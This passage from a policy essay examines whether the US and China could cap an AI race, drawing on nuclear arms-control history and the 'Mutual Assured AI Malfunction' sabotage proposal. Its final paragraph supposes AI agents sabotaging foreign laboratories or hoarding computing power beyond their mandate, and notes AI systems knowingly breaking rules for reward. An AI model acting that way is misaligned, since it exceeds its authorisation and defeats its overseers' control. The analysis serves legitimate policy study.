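The trouble is that a country can't both spend a lead and keep it. Suppose the United States is L months ahead, wants to stay at least m months ahead, and slows to a fraction r of its normal pace while China continues at full speed. It loses 1 − r months of its lead every month, so it can go slowly for

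(L − m)/(1 − r) months.

The table shows the result for a lead of six months, chosen only as an illustration.

| American pace | Willing to lose the whole lead | Must stay 3 months ahead | Must keep all 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-quarters of normal | 24 months | 12 months | 0 |
| Half of normal | 12 months | 6 months | 0 |
| Complete stop | 6 months | 3 months | 0 |

A government that refuses to lose any of its lead cannot slow down alone, however far ahead it is. The table may be too pessimistic for the other columns, because it assumes that China's pace doesn't depend on America's. The Trump administration is investigating whether Chinese companies train their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation. If they do, slower American progress would slow them too, and the lead would last longer.

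Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough. Several had said that tighter export controls would make the United States more comfortable with slowing down, but none had a clear answer. Qian concluded that the implicit answer was "the larger, the better". A few conversations are weak evidence, but they fit the official statements.

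Qian thinks the obstacle is more psychological than technical. Tests of general AI capability consistently place Chinese models months behind, yet Americans who oppose a slowdown point to China's electricity, talent or data. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian argues that it can't use this to produce much more AI without advanced chips. On talent, Qian cites research that followed 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 of whom still did six years later. This is good evidence against a mass return to China, but it provides little information about the researchers who never left.

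Critics of SALT could always find a measure, such as throw-weight, on which the Soviet Union was ahead. A government that wants to lead on every measure of AI will probably also find some on which a rival is ahead. Even an official goal of, say, a twelve-month lead would therefore settle little unless the government also specified how to measure it.

Governments may also want more or less than they say. American war plans still focused on Soviet forces long after McNamara's speeches had moved to assured destruction, and a secret AI programme could likewise have aims that no public document mentions. The open-ended language could also be partly for show. Trump has talked as if second place were worthless, but he let China buy a chip that Biden's rules had blocked.

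## Are the conditions for stopping at "enough" present in AI?

A government that has not named a limit may still come to accept one. McNamara held Minuteman to 1,000 missiles although the Air Force never settled on a number that would satisfy it. In the nuclear case, a state could accept a cap more easily when extra weapons no longer helped, its own force could survive an attack, and it could count its rival's force. It also helped if its allies felt protected and its leaders could hold the armed services, firms and legislators to the cap.

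Many scholars doubt that nuclear experience is any guide to AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, along with the usual objections to doing so. Nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Software is hard to detect, private companies lead AI development, and experts disagree about how dangerous AI is. Hatz argues that the comparison can still be useful, because discovering that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson.

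### Does extra capability stop helping?

McNamara could defend stopping at 400 delivered warheads because the Soviet Union would then have few large cities left to destroy. Nobody has found a similar point for AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) reports a correlation of more than 95 percent between the computing power that goes into a model and its score on standard tests, and says performance has improved steadily as computing power grew by fifteen orders of magnitude. (Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt a former head of Google, and Wang the founder of an AI company.) The curve for Soviet deaths had no clear bend either, but deaths could not exceed the country's population of 240 million.

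Some tasks can have a point past which better AI doesn't help. Once a model has found every flaw in the software that runs a power grid, a better model can't find any more. But governments also want AI for military research. Hendrycks and colleagues describe superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, as a way to speed up all later military innovation. The value of further gains in AI would then depend on weapons nobody has invented yet.

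Moratto (2026), in *Why the nuclear analogy is wrong for artificial intelligence*, expects any "plateau" to come only from control "of the continuum", not from a balance of power. He may be right, but steady technical progress doesn't prove it. Nuclear weapons kept improving for decades too, yet the American lead lost most of its value once more Soviet weapons could survive an attack. A plateau in AI could likewise come from what the weaker side can do.

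The stronger side could also have reason to stop because going further endangers it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns that a country racing to superintelligence might lose the race, provoke a war, or lose control of its own AI. An unneeded warhead mostly wasted money, but an AI system that its makers can't control could leave them worse off than having none. That risk gives a state a reason to stop that doesn't depend on its rival.

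Governments may not agree on where that limit is, or respect it. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the physicist Arthur Compton would accept at most a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. They fear that officials in an AI race would tolerate a risk of 10 percent or more if the alternative was falling behind.

### Can a state that is behind protect itself?

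Britain could deter the Soviet Union with 48 warheads at sea because a warhead that reached Moscow would destroy it no matter how many warheads the Soviet Union had. AI has no obvious equivalent, since a weaker model may be of little use against a stronger one. China's best protection against a superior American AI is therefore probably its nuclear weapons, provided AI can't neutralise them.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI could reveal where submarines are, find mobile missile launchers, or make missile defence work. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon disagrees because he thinks countermeasures could defeat such schemes, even if a superintelligence devised them. The Soviet Union's quieter submarines support his view to some extent, but they took years to build, and a state might not have that long if its rival's AI was improving very quickly.

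Even a secure nuclear force offers little protection against lesser harms. Hendrycks and colleagues use "subnuclear dominance" for an advantage that lets a state subdue its rivals without threatening their nuclear weapons, for example with a cyberweapon that wrecks their infrastructure. A state could threaten nuclear retaliation for such an attack, but the threat would be hard to believe unless the attack was catastrophic, so the state would also have to defend its networks.

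Being slightly behind can matter a great deal in cyber defence. Suppose a network has 1,000 flaws, the defender's AI finds 990 of them, and the attacker's better AI finds half of the remaining ten. The attacker then has five ways in and needs only one. A defender who had used the better AI first would have closed all five. There is therefore a threshold for an adequate defence, but it rises as the rival's best model improves.

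The advantage may not last. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, says in ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber* that the advantage of being first in cyber is "significant but perishable". The leader can repair its own systems before anyone attacks them and plant hidden access in its rival's systems. Once the follower has an equally good model, it can repair its systems too, though it may not find all the hidden access the leader planted.

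Allies may be easier to satisfy than they were in the Cold War, because the United States can help them defend their networks without risking its own cities. But it has to share good models to do so, and allies who depend on those models will want it to stay ahead of anyone who might attack.

### What can governments count?

Hendrycks and colleagues are optimistic about counting chips. Satellites can spot large data centres, tamper-evident cameras can confirm that chips are still there, and a chip can verify its own position to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by measuring signal delays. But Rendall and colleagues write that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. Minval Politika's *Проблема аналогии между ядерным оружием и ИИ*, a Russian version of a Foreign Affairs essay, also finds nuclear materials much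 easier to track than the ingredients of AI.

These claims are compatible, because chips are an input and capability is the output. A limit on chips would have the same weakness as SALT I, which capped launchers but not warheads. Better algorithms could get more capability from each chip, just as multiple warheads let each launcher strike more targets. If they halved the computing power needed for a given result every year, a fixed stock of chips could do as much after three years as eight times as many chips could at the start.

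In Townhall's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Taught Us How to Control Existential Technology* (2026), a former nuclear war planner recommends limits on things that inspectors can observe, such as computing power and military deployment, because "weights can be copied" (weights are the numbers that make up a trained model). This is sensible, but a limit on computing power would have to fall as algorithms improved, and each reduction would need a new agreement. Rendall and colleagues expect that algorithms will probably make it possible in the long run to build superintelligence on widely available hardware, in which case inspectors would learn very little from counting chips.

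Poor counting is dangerous even without a treaty. Rendall and colleagues point out that two countries may go to war because both expect to win. One might also enter a crisis without knowing that the other has already broken into its systems.

### Who would want more than security requires?

The government was the only buyer for Minuteman missiles, so although the Air Force and the manufacturers could lobby for more, McNamara could stop at 1,000 by refusing to pay for the next one. To cap AI, a government would have to forbid companies from building something that millions of customers would pay for. If it couldn't hold its own companies to a limit, it couldn't offer that limit to a rival either.

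AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that basing AI policy on the nuclear analogy is "conceptually flawed" because AI, as a general-purpose technology, is too different from nuclear weapons. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) finds the analogy more useful as a warning about giving a few people too much power, because the heads of AI companies decide when to release models that could eventually harm millions. She quotes two experts who write that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog to the public release" of such a capability.

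A government could try to limit only dangerous uses and leave commercial ones alone. The Townhall column suggests banning AI from authorising strategic attacks, which would cost companies almost nothing. Limiting capability is harder, because the same improvement may help a customer write software and a military hacker break it. Hendrycks and colleagues also expect economic power to depend increasingly on how many advanced chips a country has. If they are right, commercial gains are part of security, and a government has no clear way to tell when its security needs are met and further gains are only commercial.

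### Could a short lead become permanent?

A small lead matters much more if it can grow. Hendrycks and colleagues worry about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if overall progress became only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year.

This example and its numbers are invented for this report. The United States is six months ahead of China when its progress becomes ten times faster. China reaches the same point six months later and speeds up just as much. The table shows the gap in months of normal progress. In the last column, progress stops for both countries after the equivalent of 60 normal months.

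| Months after American progress speeds up | Gap if progress continues | Gap if progress stops at 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 33 | 33 |
| 6 | 60 | 60 |
| 9 | 60 | 30 |
| 12 | 60 | 0 |

After six months the United States has the equivalent of a five-year lead, although China is still only six months behind on the calendar. If progress stops, China catches up completely by the end of the year. In both columns, the lead becomes permanent only if the United States uses the gap to stop China from following, or if U.S. progress keeps getting faster.

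The Soviet Union was able to build its own bomb. The United States had a nuclear monopoly for four years and didn't use it to prevent this, although Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive strikes. Spying also shortened the American lead. Hatz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord expects key ideas in AI to leak at a similar rate, even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, where the United States designed its first bombs. That would keep rival teams close behind. A theft could erase most of the gap in the table within days, but only if the thief had enough chips to run what it stole.

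A lead in building AI may also differ from a lead in power. *Superpowers and AGI*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, considers how the United States or China might lose influence as well as gain it when AGI arrives. But even the possibility of a lasting lead makes it risky to stop while a rival continues, and fear of one could prompt a state that is behind to act before it is too late.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

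Hendrycks and colleagues propose to turn that fear into a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's "mutual assured destruction". The United States and China would each threaten to sabotage the other's AI projects in response to a bid for "unilateral AI dominance". A rival has reason to fear such a bid whether it succeeds or its makers lose control of the resulting AI.

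The threats form a ladder:

1. Spying on a project's staff and communications.
2. Covert sabotage, such as corrupting the training data or making chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants.
4. Missile attacks or other physical attacks on the same targets.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats to things that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that missiles would be necessary. They argue that hiding a data centre underground to avoid sabotage is impractical, since it could take three to five times as long to build, push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and still be open to hackers and disloyal employees. A government that expected sabotage would have little reason to begin. Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM already describes the situation between the AI powers.

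The standoff would limit only one aim, a monopoly on superintelligence. Competition would continue below that level, and Hendrycks and colleagues encourage it in chip production and drones. They don't expect the standoff to last for decades, but they hope it will give both governments time and a motive to agree on inspections.

A threat of sabotage is weaker than a threat of destruction, though. Suppose a successful bid is worth V, the project costs K whether or not it succeeds, and sabotage stops it with probability q. The bid is worth making when

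(1 − q)V > K, or q < 1 − K/V.

Sabotage has to work more than 90 percent of the time to deter a bid if success is worth ten times the cost, and more than 99 percent of the time if success is worth a hundred times the cost. A leader who believes that "whoever wins AI wins" would put the value of success, V, very high. A threat of wider war makes failure worse, but it is also harder to believe.

Detection is the most basic difficulty. A missile attack is unmistakable, but a bid for superintelligence could look like ordinary commercial work from outside. In the example above, a rival that took three months to notice would face a gap of 33 months. Rendall and colleagues think that leaders might dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it was plainly under way. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that spying on most AI companies is easy, and that states could use the threat of sabotage to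 demand inspections. AI inspectors might one day check a data centre and report only whether it was complying, without revealing its secrets.

Attribution is also a problem for them. They recommend covert attacks partly because training runs are unpredictable even without bugs, so sabotage can pass for bad luck. But a failure that looks like bad luck doesn't deter anyone, and real bad luck might look like sabotage and provoke retaliation. They answer that each side's readiness to attack should be common knowledge. That makes the general threat clear, but it doesn't help a government find out whether anyone damaged a particular project, or who did.

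Sabotage could also escalate. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something "ostensibly harmless", and they are unsure whether cyberattacks alone would be enough. They cite, among other work, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney's essay "Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work". But they think either country might risk nuclear war, as Kennedy did over Cuba, if it expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues propose to reduce the danger by agreeing on the escalation ladder in advance, developing better cyberweapons so that nobody needs missiles, and building data centres far from cities.

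Dispersed computing may be the hardest problem in the long run. If an attack has an independent 90 percent chance of disabling each site, it has a 59 percent chance of disabling every site of a five-site project, but only a 12 percent chance if the project has 20 sites. Nuclear deterrence became more stable when weapons were harder to find, but MAIM depends on AI projects being easy to hit. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that fortified data centres would undermine MAIM, and suggest an understanding not to build them, modelled on the 1972 ABM Treaty. They offer only the AI inspectors for a future in which AI needs fewer or more scattered chips.

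I find the case for MAIM persuasive as a reason for caution, but it doesn't establish that a stable cap already exists. Its supporters may also want only the part that restrains other countries. The Townhall column calls for a credible risk of sabotage against "another nation's reckless superintelligence bid", but also says that the United States must lead. Under MAIM, China would be entitled to make the same threat against an American project.

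### Four possible caps

If governments wanted to stop, they could stop at a fixed lead, parity, a standard of defence, or the ability to disable a rival's project.

| Possible cap | Can governments measure it? | Can both sides meet it? | Does it stop rising? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed lead in months | Poorly | No | No |
| Parity | Poorly | Only if they are exactly equal | No |
| A defensive standard | In part | Yes | Perhaps |
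| Ability to disable a rival's project | Poorly without using it | Yes, if neither protects its projects | Only if projects stay few and exposed |

A fixed lead fails on all three counts. Two countries can't both be six months ahead, and the leader has to keep improving whenever the follower does. The size of a six-month lead also changes over time. In the example, it was equivalent to anything from six to 60 months of progress. China is unlikely to agree to stay behind. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, and a RAND study cited by Hatz attributes this to a Soviet belief that the plan would lock in American dominance.

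Parity sets no limit, even if it sounds fairer, because both countries can be equal at any level and keep racing. Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, observes that China sees no way to ease off while it is slightly behind, and that each country must assume the other could cheat. As with warheads, both would try to get ahead to allow for error. Equality is also not necessarily safe. Hatz describes a model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues in which closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous.

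A defensive standard is the most promising of the four. A government might require its power grid, hospitals and military networks to keep working through the worst cyberattack it could simulate. It can test this by attacking its own systems, though not with a rival's secret model. Both countries can have good defences at once. The standard rises as attacking models improve, but a country can slow the rise by taking vital controls off the internet, much as putting missiles on submarines made the number of Soviet missiles matter less. The main drawback is that an AI that finds flaws to repair can also find flaws to exploit, so each country may mistake the other's defensive work for preparation to attack.

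Both countries can also have the ability to disable a rival's project, but neither can be sure of it. Demonstrating a cyberweapon shows the target what to repair. If data centres spread, the target list will grow, as it did when the Soviet Union built more silos.

Governments may eventually delegate part of the work of reaching such a goal to AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. An agent with an open-ended mandate, such as extending the national lead as far as possible, would never have a reason to stop, while one told to make a power grid withstand a certain kind of attack could finish. But a limited goal does not by itself limit the means. The agent might decide that sabotaging a foreign laboratory was the surest way to protect the grid, or it might keep acquiring computing power to raise its confidence from 99 to 99.9 percent, much as McNamara's planners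 bought missiles against unlikely threats. Rendall and colleagues note that resources and power are useful for almost any goal, and that some AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of a reward. The mandate would therefore also have to specify what the agent may do, how many resources it may use, and what level of confidence is sufficient.
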